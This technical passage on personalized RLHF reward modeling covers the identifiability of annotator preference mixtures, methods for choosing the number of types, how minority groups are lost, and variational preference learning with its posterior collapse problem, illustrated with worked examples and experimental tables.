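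Language datasets seldom have many people answering the same questions, so developers have to rely on a shared reward function to connect different prompts. With a shared function, varied questions can also distinguish populations that two equivalent questions could not. For example, suppose another pair has exactly half the reward gap for everyone in the 50–50 and 64–36 populations. A single comparison of that pair then gives 50% for the first population and 51.4% for the second.

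Chidambaram and colleagues give a much more demanding requirement. They show that one can solve for an annotator's taste vector if that person's comparisons vary in every feature direction, which takes at least as many comparisons as the reward has parameters. They expect this to be an extremely large number for realistic reward models. Their lemma also assumes that the person's choice probabilities are known, though a single answer reveals only a choice. But it recovers each person's tastes separately, while a mixture combines evidence from everyone who shares a type and can manage with far fewer comparisons from each.

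An experiment with EM-DPO on simulated survey respondents used 32 binary choices per person. EM-DPO's accuracy was within 0.025 of that of policies trained with the true country labels in all four countries. An ordinary DPO model also came that close, so the experiment is a weak test of whether 32 choices from the same person are enough to recover the types.

### One choice among three responses

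Offering annotators a third response can reveal opposite tastes even when each annotator chooses only once. Suppose the responses are a short, a medium and a long answer. Half the annotators would each choose the short answer over the medium one with 80% probability, and the medium over the long one with the same probability. The other half have the opposite preferences. When all three answers are available, only 19% of each group picks the medium one, compared with 33% of annotators who are indifferent to length.

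In pairwise comparisons, the medium answer wins half the time against either alternative. A population with a single reward could not produce this result and also, when choosing among all three answers, pick the medium one 19% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, a population with those three-way choices would pick the medium answer only 32% of the time in a pair.

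Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that one choice among at least three options can identify the whole distribution of tastes in a logit model with linear rewards. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

- The averages of $\|a\|^l$ over the population are finite for every $l\ge1$ and do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition).
- The features of the available responses vary over an open set that includes zero.
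- Tastes are independent of the features of the responses people see.
- Each choice has at least three options.

Expanding the choice probabilities shows why the third option matters. For two options, $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}-\tfrac{t^3}{48}+\cdots$ contains only odd powers after the constant, and odd powers of opposite tastes cancel. If one response leads two tied responses by $t$, the probability of choosing it is

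$$\frac{e^t}{e^t+2}=\frac13+\frac{2t}{9}+\frac{t^2}{27}+\cdots.$$

The squared term is the same for $a$ and $-a$, so it does not cancel. With enough variation in the features, the data determine the averages of all powers of the tastes, and the Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has those averages.

Two binary comparisons can do the same if they are linked to the same person. If their feature differences are $d$ and $d'$, the frequency of picking the first response both times depends on the average of $\tau(a\cdot d)\,\tau(a\cdot d')$. The leading term is the average of $(a\cdot d)(a\cdot d')/16$, which is again the same for opposite tastes. The expansion gives all the even powers, and single comparisons give the odd ones. Two binary comparisons per person therefore also identify the distribution under the theorem's other three conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues' case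 for ternary choices is strongest when annotators are anonymous or make only one choice each.

Language data meet some of the conditions better than others. The Carleman condition holds if tastes have an upper limit, which is plausible, or if they are normally distributed. It fails for lognormal tastes, which fitted the Danish travel survey best, although the distribution might still be identifiable for other reasons. The requirement of at least three options is also easy to meet. Where annotators rank several responses at a time, as InstructGPT's did, developers only need to store each ranking whole instead of as unconnected pairs.

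The independence condition extends EM-DPO's assumption about prompts to responses, so it can also fail when a model adapts its responses to the person before they choose.

The condition on features is the hardest to meet. Since only differences between responses matter, it requires sets of nearly identical responses as well as small variations in every feature direction. These variations are hard to obtain because text embeddings can have thousands of dimensions, and features such as length and detail tend to vary together. The theorem also assumes linear rewards, and Chidambaram and colleagues list extending it to nonlinear rewards as an open question.

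They tested the value of a third option on MPI, a dataset of 990 short phrases about personality. Each phrase scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. They defined three personalities by their weights on the traits: P1 = (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 = −P1, and P3 = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). P1 and P2 each made up 30% of the simulated users, and P3 made up 40%. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases, according to the logit model. For each personality, they evaluated the trained policy with the highest average reward margin. The last column below weights the accuracies by the personalities' shares of users.

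| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true personality labels | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.604 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0.580 |
| K-means and DPO, three phrases | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.573 |
| K-means and DPO, two phrases | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 | 0.561 |
| One DPO policy | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 | 0.580 |

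The binary results match what the cancellation formula predicts. P1 and P2 are equally common and have opposite preferences, so their combined choices look like those of indifferent people, and only P3's preferences show up in the data. EM-DPO performs close to chance on P1 and P2, and its weighted accuracy is no better than that of a single DPO policy. Adding a third phrase raises accuracy by 0.069 on P1 and 0.034 on P2, but lowers it by 0.017 on P3. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that EM-DPO with ternary choices performs best in both reward margin and accuracy. This does not hold for P3's accuracy or for P1's reward margin, which is 0.152 for ternary EM-DPO and 0.246 for the K-means baseline with ternary choices.

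The gain may not come only from better identifiability. Choosing one phrase out of three also gives more information than choosing one out of two, because the winner beats two alternatives. The K-means baseline improved by 0.007 to 0.016 on each personality with ternary choices. A comparison with users who each made two binary choices would help separate the two explanations. On P1 and P2, EM-DPO with ternary choices still performs far below the policies trained with true labels, although the types are identifiable in principle.

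### Rankings and larger choice sets

Full rankings provide still more information. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, in which an annotator chooses the best response by the logit formula, then the best of those that remain, and so on. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove that a mixture of $k$ types is not identifiable from full rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses. Two types therefore need at least four responses, and they prove that four are enough. They conjecture that $2k$ responses are enough for larger $k$.

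Their counterexamples work much like the two populations that matched on two equivalent questions. Within each type, all alternatives except one have the same score, so only the position of the remaining alternative in a ranking is informative. The $2k-1$ possible positions give too few equations to distinguish one set of $k$ types from another. Again, a solution with alternating signs provides the two matching populations.

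Such tied scores are unusual, and generic identifiability is much easier. For $m\ge6$ alternatives, Zhao and colleagues prove it for up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types, which gives 2 types for six alternatives, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. Rankings of the same nine responses by many annotators could in principle identify six types, even without linking one person's rankings across prompts.

Fitted types can look meaningful even when the theory doesn't guarantee that they are unique. Zhao and colleagues discuss an analysis by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Four types over five alternatives are not identifiable, and the generic identifiability theorem applies only to six or more alternatives. A different set of blocs could therefore have the same likelihood. Zhao and colleagues do not show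 that one exists, but they recommend that researchers justify the uniqueness of their results in such analyses.

Annotators rarely rank every response, so Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, examine incomplete rankings. Choices from sets of up to three alternatives cannot identify two types for all parameter values, but choices from sets of two, three and four can. The proof recovers people's second choices without asking for them. For alternatives 1 to 4,

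$$P(1\text{ first},\,2\text{ second}) = P(2\text{ from }\{2,3,4\}) - P(2\text{ from }\{1,2,3,4\}).$$

Someone who would pick option 2 when option 1 is unavailable either ranks 2 first overall or ranks 1 first and 2 second. So the share of people who rank 1 first and 2 second equals the share who pick 2 when 1 is unavailable minus the share who pick 2 when every option is available. This equation holds within each type and therefore for the mixture, so the two shares can be measured on different annotators. Zhao and Xia prove that two types are also identifiable from each person's ranked top three, or from ranked top twos combined with pairwise comparisons.

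The negative result for sets of three is consistent with the theorem by Fox and colleagues, which assumes that features vary continuously and so covers infinitely many different reward gaps. Zhao and Xia consider a finite list of alternatives, and their counterexamples use types that give nearly all of them the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with at least four alternatives overall, choices among three are enough to identify two types generically, meaning outside special cases such as these.

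### Identifiability and sample size

Identifiability only guarantees that the types can be recovered from exact probabilities. With real data, the number of annotators needed depends on how different the types are. Detecting two equally common types who pick A 80% and 20% of the time takes about 60 people with two comparisons each, but about 4,900 people if the rates are 60% and 40%. Halving the distance of both rates from 50% multiplies the number needed by about sixteen. Recovering the types is harder than detecting them. Telling the 50–50 population from the 64–36 one takes about 400 people with three comparisons each.

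The problem also becomes easier when each annotator has made enough choices to leave little doubt about their type. Fitting the mixture is then almost the same as fitting an ordinary reward model to each group, so the sample has to be large enough to do this for every group, including the smallest.

General guarantees for anonymous mixtures are scarce. In their survey, Fang and colleagues call mixtures of Bradley-Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze." Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can recover two types from anonymous pairs using polynomially many samples and polynomial time. They also leave open the case of more than two types.

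EM may stop at a local optimum even when the types are identifiable. For two types, Zhao and Xia offer an alternative based on the generalized method of moments. They choose a set of events, such as "response 3 wins against 1 and 2," and find the scores and weights whose predicted frequencies are closest to the observed ones. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow. In their experiments, the method was faster and more accurate than an EM algorithm on large datasets of incomplete rankings. However, it fits a separate score for every alternative, so applying it to a neural reward model would require further work.

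*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a sharper result for the case where user identities are known. In its model, all users share a learned list of $J$ features, and user $i$ has a weight vector $\lambda_i$ over them. Whether the learner can efficiently find every user's favorite response depends on how diverse the users are. If nobody puts weight on some combination of features, nobody's choices reveal errors in how the model computes it. A sufficient condition is that the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^{\top}$ over users has full rank, which means that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

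Under this condition, the number of comparisons needed to keep the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction in the loss requires the same number of additional comparisons. The result also assumes that each user's favorite response leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, and many comparisons may be needed if that margin is small. In a simulation with 10 users and 10 features, most mistakes occurred early in a run of 400,000 comparisons. Kang also proves that when a diversity condition slightly weaker than full rank fails, the worst-case total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

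The theorem does not cover anonymous annotators, and its condition generally could not be confirmed from single anonymous comparisons. Replacing $\lambda_i$ with $-\lambda_i$ leaves $\lambda_i\lambda_i^{\top}$ unchanged, so users with opposite vectors add to the measured diversity but cancel out in the pooled win rates.

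## Choosing the number of types and keeping small groups

To fit a mixture, developers have to decide how many types it has. They cannot choose the number by maximizing the likelihood of the training data, because a model with $K+1$ types can match any model with $K$ types by giving the extra type zero weight. Its best likelihood is therefore at least as high, and usually higher, since the extra type can fit some of the noise.

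Krueger and colleagues fitted latent class logits of increasing size to 3,579 route choices by 455 German motorists. Some of their results are below.

| Classes | Log-likelihood | AIC above its lowest value | BIC above its lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1709.8 | 495.2 | 320.7 |
| 2 | −1595.3 | 278.3 | 128.6 |
| 6 | −1457.6 | 50.9 | 0 |
| 7 | −1439.8 | 27.3 | 1.1 |
| 14 | −1384.2 | 0 | 146.9 |
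| 15 | −1383.9 | 11.5 | 183.1 |

### Penalties for extra types

The last two columns refer to the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which add a penalty for complexity:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\hat\ell + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\hat\ell + p\log n.$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the maximized log-likelihood, $p$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the sample size. The best model by each criterion has the lowest value, shown as 0 in the table. Each extra class adds six parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 6 to lower the AIC and by more than 18.4 to lower the BIC. The sixth class raises it by 19.0 and the seventh by 17.8, so the BIC is lowest at six classes. The AIC keeps falling until fourteen classes.

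AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data. BIC approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over a prior on its parameters, and it favors smaller models. BIC also depends on what counts as an observation. Krueger and colleagues set $n$, the number of observations, to the number of people. If $n$ were the number of choices instead, the five-class model would have the lowest BIC of those they report.

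The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) also penalizes uncertainty about who belongs to which type. A common approximation adds twice the entropy of the responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$ to the BIC:

$$\mathrm{ICL} = \mathrm{BIC} - 2\sum_i\sum_k \gamma_{ik}\log\gamma_{ik}.$$

An annotator with responsibilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.11 to the ICL, and one with 0.585 and 0.415 adds 1.36. This penalty for uncertain assignments suits developers who want clearly separated groups, but it counts against a real type whose members have made few choices.

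All three penalties are hard to justify for neural reward models. Suppose each type has a linear reward head with 4,096 weights, and 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each. A second type would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 14,150 to lower the BIC. Going from coin-flipping to perfect prediction of all 20,000 comparisons raises the log-likelihood by only 13,863, so the BIC would always be lowest for a single type. The head is less flexible than its parameter count suggests, because features overlap and developers often regularize it or stop training early, but it is unclear what number should replace $p$. The formulas also assume that training reaches the maximum and that the data determine every parameter. The second assumption can fail even in small mixtures, because the reward of a type with zero weight doesn't affect the likelihood.

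### Held-out data and resampling

Comparing models on held-out data avoids the need to count parameters. Krueger and colleagues repeatedly fitted their models to nine tenths of the sample and tested them on the rest. The average log-likelihood of the held-out tenth was −151.6 with six classes and −149.1 with fourteen, so the fourteen-class model predicted better, but only slightly. The geometric mean probability of the chosen route rose from about 0.655 to 0.659.

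To choose the number of types, developers can hold out whole annotators or some of each annotator's comparisons. For a new annotator, the score is the log of the mixture probability of their whole record. Scoring each comparison separately would test only the pooled choice probabilities, which a single reward might match equally well. For a known annotator, the model computes responsibilities from the training comparisons and uses them to weight the types' predictions. This tests whether the types help personalize responses for people who have already given feedback. A model can do well on one test and poorly on the other, so the choice of test should depend on whom the model will serve.

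Another approach is to refit the mixture on random subsets of annotators and check whether it keeps grouping the same people together. If it doesn't, the types may be artifacts of the sample. However, a single type is always perfectly stable, and a small group can look unstable because some subsets leave it out. If 2 of 40 annotators belong to a minority, 24% of random half-samples contain neither of them.

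### Dirichlet process mixtures

A Dirichlet process mixture lets the number of types grow with the number of annotators. Its prior can be described as assigning annotators to types one at a time. If $n_k$ of the first $n-1$ annotators have type $k$, the next one joins that type with probability $n_k/(\alpha+n-1)$ and starts a new type with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n-1)$. Larger types are more likely to gain members, and a larger concentration parameter $\alpha$ makes new types more likely. With $\alpha=1$, the expected number of types under the prior is 7.5 for 1,000 annotators and 9.8 for 10,000.

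Krueger and colleagues build their mixture multinomial logit from an equivalent description:

1. Draw fractions $\eta_1,\eta_2,\dots$ from a Beta(1, $\alpha$) distribution.
2. Give the first type a weight of $\eta_1$ and each later type a fraction $\eta_k$ of the weight that remains, so that $w_k=\eta_k\prod_{l<k}(1-\eta_l)$.
3. Draw each type's taste vector from a base distribution, such as a normal distribution.
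4. Draw people's types and choices as in a latent class logit.

They cap the number of types at 150 and fit the model by expectation-maximization, with priors on $\alpha$ and the tastes. On the motorists' data, this model had the best held-out log-likelihood of all their models, −147.8. The estimated $\alpha$ of 11.7 implies that about 44 types have at least one member. This is not good evidence for 44 kinds of motorist, because the implied number was always between 41 and 46 in four simulations of 2,000 people whose tastes had one, two or three peaks.

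Dirichlet process mixtures tend to produce tiny extra clusters. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) show that when data come from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero as the sample grows. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves more generally that the posterior does not settle on the true number of clusters when the data come from a finite mixture. The theorem covers nearly all discrete distributions, which would include the answers of annotators who all judge the same pairs.

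The reason is the prior on cluster sizes, which favors very unequal splits. Given two clusters, the probability that their sizes are $a$ and $n-a$ is proportional to $1/(a(n-a))$. With 1,000 annotators, the smaller cluster has ten or fewer members 39% of the time. The prior therefore only slightly penalizes splitting a few unusual annotators off from a large type. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports that simulations with 10,000 data points still produce too many clusters.

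Miller and Harrison recommend a prior directly on $K$, which gives the right number of types with enough data if the model of each type is correct. They expect errors in that model to affect the estimate severely. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) also warns that even slight misspecification will probably make the number of clusters grow without limit. Since real annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model only approximately, more data could keep adding types. Analysts often ignore the tiny clusters, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes a post-processing step that gives consistent estimates. However, a cluster's size is not enough to determine whether it is spurious or a real minority of annotators.

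### How a small group disappears

Suppose 10% of annotators prefer detailed answers and choose them with probability 0.7, while everyone else chooses them with probability 0.3. Before any choices, the odds that an annotator belongs to the minority are 1 to 9. Each detailed choice multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each short choice divides them by the same factor, so only the number of detailed choices minus the number of short ones matters. The probability of belonging to the minority is 0.21 when that difference is one, 0.38 when it is two and 0.585 when it is three, the first point at which the annotator is more likely than not to be in the minority.

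If everyone has made only one or two choices, assigning each person to their more likely type leaves the minority type empty. The next table shows what happens with longer records, even when the model uses the true rates and weights.

| Choices per annotator | Minority members assigned to the minority type | Share of that type who really belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 59% |
| 5 | 53% | 66% |
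| 10 | 65% | 87% |
| 20 | 89% | 95% |

Soft responsibilities would keep the minority's weight at 10%, but they can't make up for having few choices from each annotator. With three choices per annotator, 70% of the training weight for the minority's reward comes from majority annotators.

Selection rules can also remove the type. With three choices per annotator, the two-type model gains an average of 0.0065 in log-likelihood per annotator over a model with a single rate of 0.34 for everyone. The two-type model has two extra parameters, so its total gain over $n$ annotators must exceed $\log n$ to lower the BIC, which takes about 1,100 annotators. With ten choices each, the average gain is 0.095 and about 40 annotators are enough.

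Average accuracy hardly reflects the loss. Always predicting the short answer is right 66% of the time, and knowing everyone's type would raise this only to 70%. But for the minority, accuracy would rise from 30% to 70%.

### Keeping minorities without inventing types

The most direct remedy is to collect more comparisons from each person. Developers can also recruit more annotators from groups in which they expect the minority preference to be common, but this only works if an observed trait, such as country, helps to predict the hidden preference. If the minority makes up 30% of the sample, one net choice in line with the minority preference raises the probability that an annotator holds it to 0.5, and two raise it to 0.7. With targeted recruitment, the fitted weights describe the sample, so developers have to reweight annotators to estimate population shares.

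Setting a minimum weight for each type, or penalizing unequal weights, also keeps small types from vanishing. *MiCRo* adds a penalty that pulls the mixture weights for each prompt toward equality. If the pull is too strong, the minority type fills with annotators who belong to other types. If the weights in the example were fixed at one half, an annotator who made two detailed choices out of three would be placed in the minority type, and only 29% of the annotators placed there would belong to it.

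Running EM from several starting points can also help, but the solution with the highest likelihood may still split the majority in two instead of finding the minority, especially if the majority is varied.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat carelessness as a preference. Selection rules do little to prevent this, because careless annotators do choose differently, so giving them a separate type improves predictions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which careless annotators are in a hidden mode and label at random. A mixture could include this mode as an extra type that gives every response the same reward. Its only parameter would be its weight, but it would also absorb people who are truly indifferent.

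### How published models set K

Published reward models rarely estimate the number of types from the data. *MiCRo* treats it as a hyperparameter. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fixes it in advance, runs K-means from 20 starting points and leaves adaptive selection to future work. Its clusters have a low silhouette score, so annotators are not much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The paper attributes this to groups that differ in style rather than meaning, but the score would also be low if there were no distinct groups.

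Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used learned embeddings to split 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups. They did not test other numbers of groups. The pooled reward model was 52.1% accurate, and the two group models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate. They do not report the pooled model's accuracy on each group, so it is unclear how much the split helped. They also point to pairs of annotators with highly similar embeddings, with similarities of up to 0.80 for eight-dimensional embeddings. Among 21 random eight-dimensional vectors, about one pair would be at least that similar by chance.

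Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, $K$, for EM-DPO using validation data from each known group. Accuracy showed no trend as $K$ increased, but reward margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four for both datasets, even though one had only three simulated personalities. Their measure takes the best policy for each group, which gives larger mixtures more chances to score well. It also requires group labels, which real developers would not have.

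*PAL* (2024) tests the effect of a wrong $K$ more directly. Its model describes each person as a weighted combination of $K$ shared prototypes. On simulated users with two to six personas, accuracy on new comparisons from known users rose to 100% as $K$ approached the true number, given enough data. In another simulation, using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7%, but could make predictions worse when there were too few comparisons per user. New users also needed more comparisons when $K$ was larger, because the model had to estimate more weights for each.

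On real judgments of Reddit summaries, the number of prototypes hardly affected accuracy for known annotators, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Either these annotators mostly agreed, or the model failed to capture their differences.

None of these experiments shows that a model can recover the share of a small minority. The groups were equal in size in both *PAL*'s persona experiment and Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering test. In Chidambaram and colleagues' survey simulation, the smallest group was Britain, at 15% of users. EM-DPO raised accuracy for British users from 0.681 under ordinary DPO to 0.710, the largest gain of the four countries, but Chidambaram and colleagues do not report the estimated mixture weights.

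### Avoiding the choice with a continuous model

If tastes vary continuously, there is no true $K$, and a mixture will need more types as the data reveal finer differences. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a spectrum, but defend discrete types as an approximation that is easier to interpret and to identify from limited data. Vij and Krueger cite the objection that a few classes may miss much of the variation. In a continuous model, the estimate for someone who has chosen detailed responses twice can shift toward detail without assigning that person to a separate type.

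Developers of a continuous model still have to choose the number of dimensions and the shape of the distribution, and a poor choice can do more harm than a wrong $K$. On the motorists' data, the models with normal and lognormal tastes had held-out log-likelihoods of −152.5 and −152.8, slightly worse than the six-class model. Both assumed that a person's tastes for different attributes were independent. Small groups are also at risk, because a normal prior pulls annotators with few choices toward the population average.

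## Inferring a person's type from a few comparisons with a variational encoder

A variational encoder computes an annotator's position on a continuous scale from a few of their choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this kind, called Variational Preference Learning (VPL). VPL is statistically similar to a mixed logit, but it uses neural networks in place of both the fixed attributes and the simulation that economists use to infer a person's tastes.

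### From labeled pairs to a reward

VPL needs several labeled pairs from each annotator but no demographic information. It infers a latent vector $z$ from some of these pairs and uses it to predict the same annotator's other choices:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. For each labeled pair, a small network combines the embeddings of the two responses with the annotator's choice.
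3. A self-attention layer, which weighs each pair in light of the others, merges the results into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ for every coordinate of $z$.
4. The model draws $z=\mu+s\odot\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.
5. A second network takes the embedding of a new response together with $z$ and outputs the reward $r(x,y,z)$.

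The encoder produces $\mu$ and $s^2$, and the decoder turns $z$ and a response into a reward. Because step 4 is an explicit formula, errors in the predicted choices produce gradients for $\mu$ and $s$, so the two networks can train together.

The latent vector has 512 coordinates in the experiments with GPT-2 and 1,024 in those with Llama 2 7B. During training, each comparison appears four or eight times, and each time the encoder receives a different selection of the same person's pairs. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential on larger datasets.

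### The evidence lower bound

Let $S$ be the labeled pairs that go into the encoder, $q(z\mid S)$ the normal distribution that it outputs, and $c$ the choice or choices to predict. Training should make $c$ probable, but its probability is an integral over all possible positions, which has no closed form. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over draws from the encoder:

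$$\log\int p(z)\,p(c\mid z)\,dz=\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(z)\,p(c\mid z)}{q(z\mid S)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(c\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid S)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term measures how well positions drawn from the encoder predict the choices, where the Bradley-Terry model gives $p(c\mid z)$. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any choices.

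In the earlier simulation example, an annotator chose the short necklace answer twice, and the reward gap was 2, 0 or −2 with equal prior probability. If the encoder outputs the prior, the first term is −1.96 and the penalty is zero. If it outputs the exact posterior, the first term rises to −0.58 and the penalty is 0.48. The bound is then −1.06, which equals the log of the record's probability (0.347). As in EM, the bound is lower than this log probability by the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior given $c$.

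Developers usually multiply the penalty by a weight, written $\beta_z$ here to distinguish it from the KL weight in policy training. Poddar and colleagues vary it between 0 and 1 during training in simulated control tasks, such as steering through a maze. For language, they set it to 0.0001 on Pets, a small synthetic dataset about animals, and to 0 on UltraFeedback-P, where each simulated user ranks responses by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. With a weight of 0, only the prediction term remains in the objective. Noise in $z$ can then only make predictions worse, so training tends to shrink the variance, and the variance no longer measures how uncertain the model is about a person.

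### A new user at test time

Without an encoder, a developer would have to search for the best $\mu$ and $s$ for each new user. VPL's inference is called amortized because one trained network replaces these searches, spreading the computation used to train it over all users.

Suppose a new user labels four pairs and picks the shorter response each time. The language model embeds the eight responses, and the encoder maps the embeddings to the mean and variance of a distribution over $z$, without changing any network's weights. The system draws a $z$ from this distribution and passes it to the decoder along with each candidate response. If the encoder has captured the user's preference for brevity, short candidates score higher. The system can show the user the highest-scoring candidate or pass $z$ to a policy $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ trained to respond differently for different values of $z$.

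Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) timed this step in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. VPL's encoder took 0.2 milliseconds per new user, while three methods that run a new optimization for each user took 83 to 114 milliseconds. These times exclude the language model's processing of the labeled pairs. For a million users, the encoder would take about three minutes and the other methods 23 to 32 hours. But a new optimization fits the person's own choices directly, whereas an encoder may misplace someone who differs from everyone in its training data.

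Poddar and colleagues trained policies only for the control tasks. For each recorded trajectory, they drew a $z$ from the prior, used it to compute the rewards, and trained a policy that takes $z$ as an input. The policy is therefore trained only on values of $z$ that are likely under the prior. The KL penalty keeps real users' posteriors near the prior, but not when its weight is 0, as on UltraFeedback-P. In that case, a developer would do better to draw $z$ from actual users' posteriors.

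Their language experiments also assume that new users answer questions from a fixed pool, which contained 100 labeled pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. They compare this to a short survey and leave inferring $z$ from ordinary conversation to future work.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions are more informative about a user than others. For example, if everyone prefers the true answer to the false one, a user's choice between them provides no information about that user's tastes. VPL therefore selects the questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with $z$, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about $z$ from observing the answers.

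If two equally common types of user choose the short necklace answer 90% and 10% of the time, a user's answer removes an average of 0.53 bits from the initial one bit of uncertainty about their type. A question on which each type chooses the first answer 90% of the time removes none.

Poddar and colleagues choose questions as a set rather than one at a time. They sample many batches of two to eight pairs from the dataset, run the encoder on the possible answers to each batch, and keep the batch with the highest mutual information. A batch of eight pairs has 256 possible sets of answers. The search happens once, after training, and every new user gets the same batch. An adaptive version would choose the second question based on the first answer, but would need more computation for each user.

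To simplify the calculation, they also assume that all sets of answers are equally likely. This assumption can overrate questions on which people agree. Half of the calculation for such a question depends on an answer that almost nobody gives, and the encoder's output for that answer may be far from its usual range only because training never covered it.

In the control tasks, chosen questions outperformed random ones. According to the main text, they achieved equal performance with half as many questions, but the appendix gives a larger reduction, from about eight random questions to about two chosen ones.

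### Shifts and scales in the learned rewards

Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards learned for different values of $z$ could have very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for everyone. They illustrate the problem with two reward functions that have the same likelihood, one giving a pair of options rewards of 100 and 50 and the other giving them 50 and 0. But the second function is just the first with 50 subtracted from each reward, so the example shows a shift rather than a change of scale.

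Dividing rewards of 100 and 50 by ten gives 10 and 5. The gap falls from 50 to 5, and the predicted probability of choosing the first option falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.993. Unlike a shift, a change of scale therefore affects the predicted choices, but comparisons give poor information about scale when people choose consistently. The simulated users in the maze always prefer the point closer to their goal, so multiplying a correct reward by ten always improves the fit. Each user's final scale then depends on when training stops and how the network generalizes.

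Shifting and scaling a user's rewards also affect a policy differently. A constant shift has no effect on RLHF, but in a task with many steps, adding a constant at each step can make delaying the finish worthwhile. Multiplying a user's rewards by ten has the same effect on that user's best RLHF policy as dividing the KL weight by ten, and it lets that user's preferences dominate a policy trained for several people.

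The proposed remedy replaces the raw reward with the average probability that an option beats others from a comparison set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\tilde r(a,z)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{C}}\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big).$$

Adding a constant to all the original rewards has no effect on the new ones, which depend only on differences between the original rewards. Differences in scale shrink but do not disappear. If three options have original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the comparison set contains all three, their new rewards are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Multiplying the original rewards by ten changes the new rewards to 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, so their range grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of ten.

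The new reward is the Borda count computed separately for each person. It has the same drawbacks, so it does not settle how to compare rewards across types. In Poddar and colleagues' maze experiment, which used 1,000 comparison points, it still worked better than the alternatives for training a shared policy. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean failed badly, which is unsurprising because adding a constant to the rewards can bring their mean close to zero.

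### Why the latent vector stops mattering

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for everyone and the decoder ignores $z$. VPL then acts as a single reward model for all annotators. The paper attributes the collapse to two causes. First, noisy choices about varied texts are hard to compress into one vector, so early in training $z$ is mostly noise and the decoder learns to ignore it. Second, the decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict every choice on which people agree.

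These causes reinforce each other. While the decoder ignores $z$, the prediction term gives the encoder no gradient, so even a tiny KL penalty pulls the encoder's output toward the prior. Once the output matches the prior, $z$ contains no information the decoder can use. EM gets stuck in a similar way when all types start out identical.

The objective also favors collapse if the penalty weight is 1, because VPL applies the bound to one target comparison at a time. Whatever the encoder outputs, the bound cannot exceed the log of the pooled probability of that comparison, and a single reward that reproduces the pooled probabilities already reaches this limit.

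For the two necklace types with rates of 90% and 10%, a model that ignores $z$ predicts 50% and scores −0.69 per comparison. An encoder that identifies every annotator's type perfectly raises the prediction term to −0.33 but incurs a penalty of 0.69 on each comparison, for a total of −1.02. Identifying the types improves the score only if $\beta_z$ is below 0.53. If the penalty instead applied once to a record of ten choices, the total would be −0.39 per comparison, and identifying the types would beat ignoring them even at $\beta_z = 1$. The penalty is therefore harder to offset when each person has made few comparisons.

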